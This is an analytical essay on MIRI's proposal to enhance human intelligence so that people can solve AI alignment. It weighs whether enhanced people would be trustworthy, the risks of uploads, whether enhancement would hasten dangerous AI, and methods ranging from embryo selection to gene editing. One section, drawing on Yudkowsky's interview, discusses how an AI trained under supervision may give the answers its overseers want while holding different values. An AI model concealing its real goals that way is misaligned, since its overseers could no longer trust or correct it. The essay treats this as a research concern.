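MIRI expects enhanced humans to have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as other people. It thinks that even an AI trained to sound human differs enormously from humans in how it thinks and what it wants, and is very hard for people to understand. It sees no particular reason to expect such a gap between ordinary people and modestly smarter ones. The enhanced humans would also design a superintelligence rather than become one, so they wouldn't have to stay sane and decent while their minds grew millions of times larger.

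MIRI's evidence is the most intelligent people alive today. They have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and MIRI adds on its page for biologists and funders that some of them are very altruistic. People also have some chance of telling who is really kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. MIRI cites no studies for any of this, but the claim is modest, since it only requires very intelligent people to be about as decent as others.

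In his 2023 interview, Patel asked Yudkowsky why AI would not get the same head start, since developers train language models on human writing. Yudkowsky answered that an actor who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer does not become her. He said that a model learns to predict everyone on the internet, so it learns to switch characters as soon as the text shows who is speaking. No human grows up that way. He also said that his parents tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew, but he learned to give the answers they wanted while taking his real values from the science fiction in their library.

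The story supports Yudkowsky's point about AI, because good answers under supervision can hide different values. It also limits what "pre-aligned" can mean. His parents could not pass on their religion to him, even though he had the same kind of brain as they did. An enhanced child might likewise reject whatever its parents and teachers hoped for. MIRI can rely only on the weaker claim that the child's values will fall within the human range, which includes the values of some very bad people.

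In an online discussion, a defender of germline engineering, which changes the genes a child is born with, guessed that about 99% of people are kind or at least not actively harmful when they have the choice. A critic replied that the wars and genocides of the twentieth century easily refuted this. The defender agreed that conflict between large groups was worrying, but saw little connection with a few unconventional parents having very intelligent children. Even if the figure is right, a team of 100 people picked at random would have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful person, so a project to build a superintelligence would have to choose and supervise its members carefully.

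### The safeguards and the risk of a power grab

MIRI accepts that a weaker kind of "human alignment problem" would remain. Any large project has principal-agent problems, which arise when the people doing the work have different aims from the people they work for. MIRI thinks these problems matter much more in a group that is creating a superintelligence, but expects them to be manageable under three conditions:

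- The participants are visibly altruistic and charitable from the start.
- Their intelligence increases only slowly.
- They work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives.

MIRI still calls it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. It argues that this problem is more tractable than a company's attempt to control a mind nobody understands, though it doesn't claim to have a solution. The comparison is partly fair, because societies have centuries of experience in limiting the power of ambitious people, and an enhanced human still has one body, needs sleep and depends on others. But the enhanced humans would be designing something far more powerful than themselves, and outsiders could not follow their work. A small faction could give the superintelligence goals that favoured the faction, possibly without anyone else noticing until it was running.

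The safeguards also fit adults much better than children. Ordinary people can judge an adult volunteer's character before the enhancement begins and watch for changes as it proceeds. But Benson-Tilsen expects germline engineering to be the method that works, and nobody can judge an embryo's character. The child would have the full enhancement from conception, so enhancing people "slowly" could only mean taking smaller steps from one generation to the next. An institution could wait until the children grew up and recruit the kindest, but by then the candidates would be cleverer than their examiners and better at faking kindness if they wanted to.

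Benson-Tilsen also rejects the idea of reserving enhancement for good people. In January 2026 he published *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a long list of ways human intelligence amplification (HIA) might make AI more likely to destroy humanity. He assumes that anyone could use the technology, because he thinks restricting access would be largely infeasible and morally fraught. An institution could still choose whom it employs, so MIRI's safeguards might protect the alignment project itself, but they wouldn't cover enhanced people who worked elsewhere.

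One danger on his list resembles a power grab, though no one involved would intend harm. The first enhanced people might form a close community, share the same mistaken beliefs about AI and fail to correct one another. Other people might trust them too much, and the group might then persuade society to let it build an unsafe AI.

### Breeding people to be friendly

Patel suggested to Yudkowsky that breeding humans over many generations for friendliness, cooperation and intelligence would simply produce very intelligent humans who were friendly and cooperative. Yudkowsky agreed that this would have a great advantage, because the breeders would start with minds very similar to their own, many of them already nice. But he warned that selecting for one trait also changes whatever is correlated with it. If the breeders tried to make people nicer than anyone has ever been, they would go outside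 the range that human psychology evolved to handle, and "weird stuff will happen to those people". He thought a textbook on animal breeding would describe plenty of the pitfalls.

Paul Christiano has used a similar example against MIRI's account of AI. He thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for AI training and animal breeding a better one, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction) would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only far beyond present human abilities.

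After the 2025 book came out, a critic argued that Christiano's example would be a huge blow to it, because a whole chapter denies that developers can choose an AI's goals through training. The critic had found no reply from MIRI. A MIRI staff member who is not a technical researcher then gave a personal one, comparing AI training to the evolution of tigers. Deer and other prey have trouble telling orange from green, so natural selection made tigers hard for their prey to see but left them bright orange to human eyes. The staff member argued that developers likewise change only the behaviour they know how to test, while everything else about the AI can vary freely. Breeders of dogs or humans have the advantage of starting with a known creature that they can change only so far, yet dog breeders still produced bulldogs and pugs that have trouble breathing.

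The critic answered that AI training has advantages of its own. Developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, while nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. Training also seems to favour simple solutions over the countless strange ones that would pass the same tests. The critic still thought extinction quite probable, but for the different reason that developers don't know which examples would produce the values they want. The staff member thought the burden was on developers to prove their methods safe.

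MIRI can consistently hold that breeding would work on humans and that training will fail on AI, because the starting points differ. But this reply weakens the book's case. If selection works from a good enough starting point, a model trained on a vast amount of human writing might start close enough, and MIRI has to show that it doesn't. Yudkowsky's comparison with an actor explains why a model's human-sounding answers are weak evidence, but it doesn't show what the model itself is like.

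The bulldog example also counts against enhancement, since scientists who select for intelligence could change something else without noticing. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) claimed that many genes associated with intelligence are also associated with antisocial tendencies and with conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. Benson-Tilsen replied that the main link he knew of was a slight positive correlation with autism, about 0.2, and that high IQ tends to go with less mental illness of other kinds. Parents could also select against the risk of autism, and scientists could leave out genes known to have unwanted effects.

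His reply is reassuring about diagnosed illness, but MIRI's case depends more on kindness and honesty. Benson-Tilsen himself says that personality is much harder than intelligence to predict from genes. Scientists might therefore raise intelligence for a generation before they could tell whether they had also made people slightly less kind.

### People beyond the known range

The good character of existing geniuses is direct evidence only about people of their ability, and MIRI wants people one or two steps smarter. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objected that this brings back the original problem, because the hard part of alignment is raising intelligence without changing a mind's preferences, and nobody knows how to do that for humans either.

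Genetic enhancement at least lets most of the mind develop in the ordinary way. The child grows a human brain, in a human body, from gene variants that other people already carry. But many variants that are harmless separately might have unexpected effects together. Benson-Tilsen limits his target to 7 SD because he thinks that changing the process that creates humans carries many risks and that going further would add to them unnecessarily. He also concedes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that nobody understands what thinking is like at the extremes.

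Society might have trouble with enhanced people even if they started out with ordinary motives. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that ordinary adults would be worse at teaching them values, offering them friends and sympathy, understanding their work, and noticing when they were lying or overconfident. Enhanced people might also see how the world is run and conclude that it needs a reckless shake-up. Another critic, commenting on *New cause area*, expected many of them to have rich, driven parents who had taught them from birth that they were superior, and doubted that people raised this way would be immune to alignment problems.

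Benson-Tilsen compares the general danger to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Enhancement aimed at IQ could likewise make people more capable without making them wiser.

One proposed remedy is to enhance character as well as intelligence. A third commenter on *New cause area* thought people should fear "unaligned" superintelligent humans as they fear unaligned AI, and suggested that a charity could offer free cognitive enhancement to anyone who also accepted moral enhancement, such as greater empathy. But this is close to what Yudkowsky warned Patel about. A modest increase in empathy, within the existing human range, might be safe, whereas trying to produce extraordinary goodness would add a second unknown to that of cognitive enhancement.

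MIRI's argument holds up well for modest genetic enhancement. A child who grew up as able as the best living scientists would resemble people whom others already know how to live and work with. Someone one or two steps beyond Einstein would be a short extrapolation from such people, which is a much better basis for trust than anything developers can offer about a superintelligence. The evidence is thin for enhancement to seven standard deviations above average, because probably nobody that far above average has ever lived. Confidence should fall as the enhancement grows. The most important of MIRI's three conditions is that enhancement happen slowly, because people could then stop if the early results were bad.

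### Uploads

A biological brain has to fit inside a skull, while a simulated one could run faster, on more hardware and in many copies. Even Yudkowsky called uploading quite dangerous, though less so than AI, and *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* explains why people's values might change more in an upload than under the other methods it covers. The structures beneath the brain's outer layer have a lot to do with what people want, but they are more varied than that layer, so modeling them accurately would take much more research. A simulation might therefore reproduce someone's reasoning before it reproduced what they cared about.

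Scientists would also have to fill gaps in their knowledge by trying different details and keeping whatever seemed to work. This differs greatly from a human childhood and resembles the training that MIRI distrusts in AI. Benson-Tilsen adds that even a partly successful simulation could be a major advance towards dangerous AI.

A faithful copy of a kind person might still cause a disaster by accident. In an online discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, one participant imagined an uploaded person left running for millions of subjective years at superhuman ability. The upload might destroy everyone else with a physics experiment that went wrong, or merge everyone into a single mind because it had calculated that this was best. Another participant replied that anyone so capable should be much better at foreseeing accidents, and proposed uploading many people with different values and enhancing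 them slowly, so that none became far more powerful than the rest. The first answered that humans might be unable to control people so much smarter than themselves, and that even the wisest humans make mistakes.

The risk from uploads depends heavily on how long they run. If an upload had a 1 in 100,000 chance (an invented figure) of causing a catastrophe in each year it lives through, the total risk over the thousand years in Yudkowsky's 2025 sketch would be about 1%. Over a million years, a catastrophe would be practically certain unless the upload became more careful. Ten uploads working for a thousand years would have a combined risk of nearly 10%, so a larger and more varied group is safer only if its members can stop one another's mistakes.

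Both participants thought uploads would probably be safer than a superintelligence made by machine learning. That seems right, because an upload at least begins as an attempt to copy a human. But anyone who accepts MIRI's view of AI should require much more than "safer than AI". MIRI's reasons for trusting modestly enhanced humans barely apply to uploads until someone shows that a simulation preserves a person's motives, and that those motives would survive centuries of life at high speed.

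### Whether enhancement would bring dangerous AI sooner

Even if enhanced researchers were trustworthy, other enhanced people could build dangerous AI first and leave the world worse off. Several people raised this worry with Benson-Tilsen, who realised he had always taken the benefits of enhancement for granted. In November 2025 he published *HIA and X-risk part 1* under his blogging name, tsvibt, giving his reasons for thinking enhancement would lower the risk.

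He began with the reversal test, a check for bias towards the status quo. Hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest one, so more intelligence would probably help. He admitted this was not really a proof.

His more substantial argument is that good results usually require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing one requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Developers can also learn from failed attempts to make AI more powerful, while alignment has to work on the first critical try. Alignment therefore depends more on thinking and less on trial and error, so it should gain more from better thinkers.

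He also hoped that enhancement would weaken the motive for building AI. Millions of human geniuses could cure diseases and invent new technology, so companies would find it harder to claim that only AI could. Smarter AI researchers might also see the danger more clearly. Those who did not might become discouraged if many clearly more capable people kept telling them to stop.

Two months later, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he looked for every reason he might be wrong. He doesn't believe all the arguments he lists, but says some give him "real pause". He divides research on making AI more capable into "Red" and "Blue". Red research scales up ideas that already work, using large, expensive training runs. Blue research looks for fundamentally new ideas, often with only an ordinary computer and conversations with colleagues.

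Enhancement would probably speed up Blue research most directly, because that research still needs ideas that are hard to come up with. The work is also technical, ambitious and full of puzzles, so it might attract enhanced people. Red research needs new ideas less, but the companies doing it can offer money and prestige, and they might recruit enhanced people aggressively. Fear of falling behind enhanced competitors could make these companies hurry even more, and governments might also hurry if a rival country had enhanced people and refused to share the method.

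Alignment research could gain less from the same people, for several reasons:

- AI developers have many partly working systems to improve and can see what works, while the most important alignment problems may appear only in AI that is already dangerous.
- A new training method can be combined with many existing ones, while progress in alignment often consists of discovering that a whole class of solutions cannot work.
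- Many developers can work on separate projects at once, but an alignment researcher has to understand most of the known obstacles before starting, so extra people tend to repeat one another's work.
- Alignment depends more on patience, humility and wisdom, which IQ measures poorly.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment benefits mainly from a larger number of extremely intelligent people, while AI development also benefits from a larger number of people who are merely bright. For a rough comparison using the bell curve, suppose every child in a generation of 100 million gained 15 IQ points. The number above 160 would rise more than fortyfold, from about 3,200 to 135,000. The number above 130 would rise only sevenfold, but by more than 13 million people. The additional people above 160 would help alignment but also Blue research, and the extra millions above 130 could help companies scale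 up what they already had.

Enhancement would not be enough if it sped up AI development and alignment research equally. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of both from today, they would be 10 and 30 years away, and AI would still arrive first. The gap would shrink from 40 years to 20, which would help only if the world could hold AI back. A supporter of the idea, commenting on *Genetic enhancement*, said it would succeed only if the traits parents choose affected safety and risk unequally. The supporter gave enhancement a 20–30% chance of making a major difference, and thought even that might be too optimistic.

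Regulation might also fall behind. Politicians need time to understand a danger, persuade others and negotiate, and most of the people who would have to do this are already alive and would gain little from enhancement. Arguments over enhancement could distract them or set countries against each other. Benson-Tilsen also sees an answer to his own reversal test here, since present institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change in either direction could leave them less able to control a dangerous technology.

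A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubted that intelligence leads people to see the danger from AI. The commenter estimated that some 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk, even after years of public warnings. The commenter later lowered the estimate, but still asked how much good strategic judgement people would have after enhancement, and called this probably the most important question in deciding whether to support enhancement. Benson-Tilsen agreed that it was a good question and tentatively answered that good strategic judgement requires high intelligence together with other rare traits that nobody has identified. He thought more intelligence would greatly help people who already had those traits, but would be a poor substitute for them in everyone else.

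The commenter's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Most very intelligent people work in other fields and may never have examined the arguments, and some who have examined them disagree with MIRI. But the evidence does count against the hope that brilliant AI researchers would see the danger and stop. The leaders of AI companies are already highly intelligent, and many of them continue their work despite having said publicly that it could be catastrophic.

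The hope that human geniuses would make AI unnecessary has a similar weakness. In a reply to *New cause area*, one critic argued that companies are building AI because they think they can and because they expect it to be cheaper than humans, easier to control, available much sooner and able to work without sleep, not because they fear a shortage of clever people. When another commenter questioned him, Benson-Tilsen said he was quite uncertain whether enhancement would change developers' minds, and encouraged someone to study what would persuade them to stop building AI.

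In March 2026 he still thought enhancement would probably reduce the risk, but wrote that he was "not sure". He had become pessimistic about alignment after researching it for about a decade, and did not know whether enhanced children were more likely to solve it or to find some other way of making the world safe. His worries about Red research would matter much less under a halt, since inspectors can look for large data centres. Blue research would be harder to stop, because a few enhanced theorists could continue it unnoticed with ordinary computers.

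## How much enhancement is wanted, and by what means

MIRI and Benson-Tilsen both want people more capable than any scientist in history. MIRI asks for people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann but doesn't give a number. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen asks for many people 7 SD above average, which would be an IQ of 205.

### The two targets

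These targets may be fairly close together. If Einstein or von Neumann was the most capable of the roughly two billion people alive in 1930, he was about 6.1 SD above average. If a step is about one SD, one step further would be about 7 SD. The comparison is loose, since nobody knows whether the greatest scientists would also have had the highest IQ scores.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that about 1 person in 10^12 reaches 7 standard deviations (SD) above the mean in ability, so the expected number alive today is about 0.01. He wants people this able to work on the philosophical problems, and aims no higher in order to limit the risks, but he doesn't show that 7 SD is the right level. Nobody of any ability has solved these problems, so the required level could as easily be 5 SD or 9 SD.

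An IQ of 205 also has no tested meaning, because testers have nobody at that level to measure. They could write a harder test to rank enhanced people against one another, but they couldn't place those people on a bell curve that contains nobody like them. Benson-Tilsen uses IQ because it is measurable, and calls it a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability. An enhancement programme could judge its success better by giving people hard problems with checkable answers.

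Small gains for everybody would not meet either target. A commenter on *New cause area* claimed that a charity working against lead poisoning can raise IQ for less than $1 per point. Benson-Tilsen supports such work, but it mostly prevents lead from reducing people's ability, and he wants to raise the upper limit. He also points out that the gain from removing lead can't be repeated once the lead is gone.

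### Genetic scores

Most of the serious proposals rely on a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from a person's DNA. Researchers compare the DNA of a very large number of people to estimate how strongly each common genetic variant is associated with the trait, then add up the estimates for the variants a person carries.

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each very slightly. In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), GeneSmith and kman estimate that there are between 10,000 and 24,000, with an average effect of about 0.2 IQ points. A variant's effect mostly doesn't depend on which others are present, so the combined effect of several variants is roughly the sum of their individual effects.

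Benson-Tilsen likes this approach because it copies what nature has already done. Scientists only need to know which genomes tend to go with more capable brains, and the billions of people alive provide natural experiments on that question. They don't have to understand how a brain produces good ideas. Brain implants and uploads would require someone to work out how to make a brain think better, which is much harder.

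### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy embryo selection. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, a company uses it to score the embryos, and the couple decides which one to implant. The couple can only choose among combinations of their own genes that chance has produced, because nobody changes any DNA.

The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of *n* embryos, in standard deviations, is about

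*E*(*n*) × √(*R*²/2).

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in the trait that the score explains, and *E*(*n*) is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. The formula halves *R*² because the genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population. For ten embryos, *E*(*n*) is 1.54. If the score explains 10% of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × √0.05, or about 0.34 SD, which is 5 IQ points. A gain of 7 SD is about 20 times as large.

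The result depends on which *R*² goes into the formula. A score can predict differences between strangers partly because people with certain variants tend to grow up in richer or better-educated families. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same family, so the formula needs the *R*² for differences between siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) measured this in non-identical twins from England and Wales. For general cognitive ability at about age 25, the association with the score was 0.30 among unrelated people but 0.15 within pairs of twins. Squaring 0.15 gives an *R*² of about 0.02.

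Nucleus Genomics, an American company that sells embryo screening, claims a much higher figure. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company announced a new score in September 2026 that it said explains about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev put the maximum for any score of this type at 14%, based on a large study of siblings.

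| Source of *R*² | *R*² | Gain from the best of ten embryos | How many times larger 7 SD is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, within pairs of twins | 0.02 | about 2.5 IQ points | 43 |
| Round number for illustration | 0.10 | 5 points | 20 |
| Gusev's upper limit | 0.14 | 6 points | 17 |
| Nucleus | 0.19 | 7 points | 15 |

Nucleus advertises a larger number, 14 points, which is the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. A couple who picks the best embryo instead of a random one gains only half of that. The same formula gives almost exactly the company's 14.3 points, so the company's arithmetic is sound if the 19% is right.

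Nucleus's 19% can exceed Gusev's limit because the company corrected for measurement error in the test. The volunteers took a short reasoning test, which measures ability imprecisely. If its reliability is about 0.6, a corrected 19% corresponds to about 11% of the variance in their actual scores. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about ability rather than luck on one test, but it means the company's figure isn't directly comparable with uncorrected ones like Lin's. Lin and colleagues also used an older polygenic score, so the true figure for the best polygenic scores of 2026 probably lies between the two.

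An average gain is a poor guide to how any one child will turn out. A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ, and the company said it would appeal. Both could be partly right. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, a child chosen for the top score among ten would average 7 points above a random choice, but would still be less intelligent than a randomly picked sibling about three times in ten. For comparison, Gusev notes that one person's results on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average.

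Adding embryos increases the gain only slowly. Gusev calculates that a couple would need about 1,000 embryos to double the gain from ten, and he considers even ten healthy embryos an optimistic number. A more accurate genetic score would help somewhat more. Nucleus says its score captures about 62% of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. If so, a score that captured all of it would raise the gain with ten embryos from 7 points to about 9.

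### Repeating the selection

Breeders get large changes by selecting again in every generation. If each round added 0.34 SD, reaching 7 SD would take about 20 rounds, or roughly 500 years at 25 years per human generation.

A laboratory might do the same thing without waiting for each generation to grow up. Scientists would take cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs or sperm, combine these with others, and select again. Making eggs from ordinary body cells is called in vitro gametogenesis. The cryptocurrency billionaire Brian Armstrong imagines clinics using it to produce thousands of eggs from a client's blood or skin, according to Mother Jones (2026). Even with Nucleus's score, choosing once among 1,000 embryos would add only about 15 points, so repeating the selection matters more than choosing from more embryos.

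Benson-Tilsen favours a variant called iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, shuffles a parent's two sets of chromosomes into one new set. Scientists would make cells go through meiosis in a dish, keep the cells with the highest scores, and repeat. He thinks this could raise the score by more than 10 SD in a few months for roughly $100,000, but someone must first find a way to induce meiosis in cells that can then keep growing in culture.

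### Building a better genome

Repeated selection is one form of what Benson-Tilsen calls germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell that contains many variants associated with high IQ. Scientists could also edit the variants into a stem cell or assemble the best chromosomes from several cells. *Embryo editing for intelligence* (2016), an early analysis that its author has since marked obsolete, points out that selection needs a batch of embryos to choose from, while editing could work on a single one.

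Benson-Tilsen divides the work into four tasks:

1. Find out which genome would produce a genius. He considers this solved well enough.
2. Make a cell with that genome. He thinks this is probably not very hard.
3. Find out which epigenetic marks the cell needs. These are chemical tags that help determine which genes are active, and an embryo develops properly only if it starts with the right ones. Scientists don't fully understand them.
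4. Give the cell those marks. This is the main bottleneck.

He thinks scientists might partly avoid the last two tasks by using chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised eggs, which already carry the right marks.

His estimate of the gain starts from a published score that explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ. The square root of 0.12 is a little over a third, so raising the score by 10 SD should raise IQ by more than 3.3 SD, or 50 points. But this prediction uses the population figure, and an engineered genome benefits only from effects that the genes themselves cause. Using the 0.15 that Lin and colleagues found within families instead of a third, the gain would be about 22 points, and with Nucleus's figure it would be about 65.

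None of these gains would take an average child to 7 SD, but they would change how many children reach that level. Suppose that parents of average ability have a million engineered children, whose IQs vary around the new average as widely as people's do now. With a gain of 22 points, almost certainly none of the children would be above 7 SD. With 50 points, about 100 would be, and with 65 points, several thousand. Benson-Tilsen's "many people" at 7 SD therefore depends heavily on how well scores predict differences between siblings, which researchers still dispute. Parents far above average would improve the odds.

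The children would still need 20 to 25 years to grow up before they could do research, according to a commenter on *New cause area*. Benson-Tilsen suggests that more funding now could mean having enhanced people ready to help in 40 years instead of 50. Together, these estimates would give scientists 15 to 20 years to finish the technology.

### Editing the brains of adults

GeneSmith and kman had been interested in embryo selection, but progress in AI made them fear there would be too little time for children to grow up, so they started with adults. They wanted to make existing alignment researchers more intelligent, since those researchers already knew the subject.

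The original CRISPR gene-editing tool cuts both strands of the DNA, which often damages it. Base editors, first built in 2016, change a single letter without cutting both strands, and prime editors can rewrite up to about a hundred letters. GeneSmith and kman proposed packing the genetic instructions for such an editor into tiny bubbles of fat, which some COVID vaccines use to deliver the instructions for a piece of the virus. A doctor would inject the bubbles into a vein, the blood would carry them to the brain, and the brain cells would build the editor.

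They estimated how much of the benefit would be lost compared with perfect edits in an embryo:

- About half of the intended edits would succeed in an average brain cell.
- A variant would have about half its usual effect, because many of these genes do their work while the brain is developing.
- Editors could reach about 90% of the variants.
- About 98% of the variants lie outside the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and only those are safe to edit.
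- Unwanted changes to the DNA would cancel about 5% of the benefit.

The product of these is about 21%, so with 2023 data, edits that would add 30 IQ points in an embryo would add about 6 in an adult. GeneSmith and kman thought that 2,500 edits might add over 100 points if three million people took an IQ test and shared their DNA. In 2023 they had data on only about 135,000 people, and they blamed the shortage on a taboo against studying the genetics of intelligence.

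Benson-Tilsen is less hopeful and puts an optimistic ceiling at 2 to 3 SD, because adults are past their most important periods for learning, many of the genes are no longer active and many cells would never receive the edits. Gene editors also damage DNA, and he considers it difficult to deliver them to the brain. The liver traps most of the fat bubbles that would carry them through the blood, and the barrier that protects the brain keeps out most of the rest. GeneSmith and kman had found separate experiments that dealt with many of these difficulties, but nobody had combined them into a working treatment. For comparison, one existing cancer therapy that adds a single gene to a patient's blood cells costs $500,000 to $1 million.

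Even a gain of 2 SD could be valuable, since it would raise a researcher's IQ from 145 to 175. Unlike an embryo, an adult could also consent to the treatment. But a gain of that size would not produce people at 7 SD unless they started at 5 SD.

### Brain interfaces and neurofeedback

Surgeons can already implant electrodes that connect a brain to a computer. Benson-Tilsen doubts this would make anyone much better at solving philosophical problems, because programmers don't know what the computer should do with the signals. He has more hope for connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons can organise themselves usefully.

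Brain implants could link distant areas of the same brain. Long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests it matters for intelligence, and electronic links would be faster than nerve fibres. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a large effect would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so surgeons can't safely add a hundred times as many. Connecting two people's brains might require far fewer links, and he thinks somebody will probably be able to try it soon, though it is unclear whether two connected people would think any better than two people talking.

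Neurofeedback, the brain-scanner training that Yudkowsky suggested in 2023, needs no surgery. Benson-Tilsen rates it above brain stimulation, drugs and memory training but still expects a weak effect. Even if it did nothing for IQ, it might be worth trying for Yudkowsky's narrower purpose of getting people to rationalise less.

All of these methods would work on trained adults, so nobody would have to wait for children to grow up. The wait would last until scientists made one of the methods effective.

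Benson-Tilsen also lists two more speculative ideas. Doctors might give adults signalling molecules that restore their childhood ability to learn, but the brain may have permanently lost the necessary connections. Surgeons might transplant more than 100 million new neurons, but scientists can't yet grow high-quality neurons or be sure that transplanted ones would join the existing network.

### Uploading

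Scientists running a scanned brain as a simulation could inspect everything that happened inside it, repeat a train of thought exactly, and test one change at a time. They could also use faster hardware and run more copies, so the gain has no obvious upper limit.

The main gap in the knowledge needed for uploading is that neuroscientists understand something of what a neuron does in less than a second, but little of what it does over more than about five seconds. Benson-Tilsen thinks these slower processes are essential to the kind of thinking he wants. Experiments on a whole simulated brain would also be extremely expensive, and the parts are hard to test separately because nobody knows exactly what each should do. Uploading has to produce a working human brain from nothing, whereas the other methods start with one. An upload of a trained researcher could start work at once, but no one can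 say when the first upload will exist.

| Method | Estimated gain | Main obstacle | Time before the person can do research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ten embryos | 2.5 to 7 IQ points | Siblings differ too little | 20–25 years |
| Germline engineering | 50 points or more, according to Benson-Tilsen | Epigenetic marks | 20–25 years, once the method exists |
| Adult gene editing | About 6 points with 2023 data; at most 2–3 SD, according to Benson-Tilsen | Getting editors into brain cells | No childhood, once the method exists |
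| Brain interfaces | Unknown | Too few connections, damage to neurons | Surgery and practice, once the method exists |
| Neurofeedback | Probably small | No known way to get a large effect | Training only |
| Uploading | No obvious limit | Slow processes in neurons | None, once the method exists |

Germline engineering is the only method on the list with both a supporting calculation and a large enough gain to meet Benson-Tilsen's target. He writes that it "is the way that will work". His confidence far exceeds the evidence, because the most difficult step is unsolved and the calculation extrapolates a score well beyond the people it was derived from.

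### What geneticists say about prediction and side effects

Several geneticists and psychologists think the scores are too weak to support even the products now on sale. Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, told Mother Jones that selecting embryos to get intelligent children was "pretty impossible" at present. The article cites a 2019 estimate that choosing among five embryos would gain 2.5 IQ points, about half of what Nucleus claims for its new score. Von Stumm's objection is a strong one against selection, but it doesn't settle whether engineering would work, because engineers could combine far more favourable variants than any natural embryo contains.

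The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls it experimental and notes that most of the data comes from models rather than the children's later lives. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that the scores also predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the volunteers. Nucleus tested its intelligence score on siblings of European ancestry.

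Gusev also cites research that separated the effects of a child's own genes from effects associated with the parents' genes. For cognitive ability, the correlation between the two was about −0.59. Taken literally, this means that variants that raise a child's cognitive ability when the child carries them tend to lower it when the parents carry them. Gusev suspects instead that some unknown distortion affects the studies, in which case it probably affects the scores too.

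Editing raises a further difficulty that selection mostly avoids. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant with no effect on IQ can predict high IQ because it sits next to one that raises it. A couple who select an embryo get both variants, but an editor who changes only the one with no effect achieves nothing, and might make thousands of such edits, each with some risk of damage. GeneSmith and kman hoped that larger studies would show which variant in each cluster is responsible.

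Variants can also affect several traits at once. GeneSmith and kman, like Benson-Tilsen, would leave out variants with bad effects, and they think enough others would remain. That works only for side effects that somebody has measured. Fyodor Urnov, who develops gene therapies at Berkeley's Innovative Genomics Institute, considers it close to impossible to calculate a person's genetic risk of schizophrenia. If he is right, gene editors couldn't be sure they weren't raising that risk.

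### How far the predictions stretch

The scores come from people within the ordinary range, where simple addition seems to work. Lin and colleagues checked whether the relation between score and ability bends at the high or low end and found no sign of it. But Benson-Tilsen wants to raise the score by 10 SD, and hardly any of the few thousand people in Lin's sample would have been more than 3 or 4 SD above average on it.

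GeneSmith and kman's model implies that a person with every favourable variant would have an IQ of about 900. They don't believe this, and compare the idea to reaching the moon by climbing a very tall ladder, but they still expect the model to hold somewhat beyond the present human range. Animal breeding gives them some support, since breeders have made chickens far heavier than their wild ancestors, though many of the birds have trouble with their legs and hearts.

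Evolution provides another reason for caution. If a simple change to the brain made people more intelligent with no drawbacks, natural selection should already have spread it. Benson-Tilsen accepts this argument, known as Algernon's law after the mouse in a science-fiction story, but sees several ways around it. For example, a brain that burns more energy was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce, but is hardly one now. Natural selection is also too weak to remove every slightly harmful mutation, and engineers could remove many more. These are good reasons to expect that some improvement is possible, but they don't establish whether it will continue for another 2 SD or another 7.

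Scientists could find out by enhancing in stages, and MIRI wants people to go slowly in any case. With embryos, though, scientists could judge each stage only once the children were old enough to test reliably, so even one cautious intermediate step could add a decade or two.

### Companies, laws and money in 2025 and 2026

Nucleus, Herasight, Orchid and Genomic Prediction sell embryo screening for traits or diseases that depend on many genes. Nucleus had raised about $32 million by January 2025. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, reports that Herasight screens for height, longevity and IQ. Orchid says it doesn't screen for IQ. Herasight's communications director told Mother Jones that looking at an embryo's IQ score in isolation was "borderline nonsense", and that parents should first consider serious health risks.

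Companies that want to edit embryos are at a much earlier stage. Preventive started in 2025 with $30 million from investors including Armstrong and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Manhattan Genomics, which started the same year, has not named its backers. Both say they want to prevent disease, not make babies more intelligent. Urnov doesn't believe such companies and thinks their only purpose is to improve babies. Bootstrap Bio was open about wanting to raise intelligence, but it has closed for lack of money. Mother Jones reports that its founders wrote the 2023 essay on adult editing.

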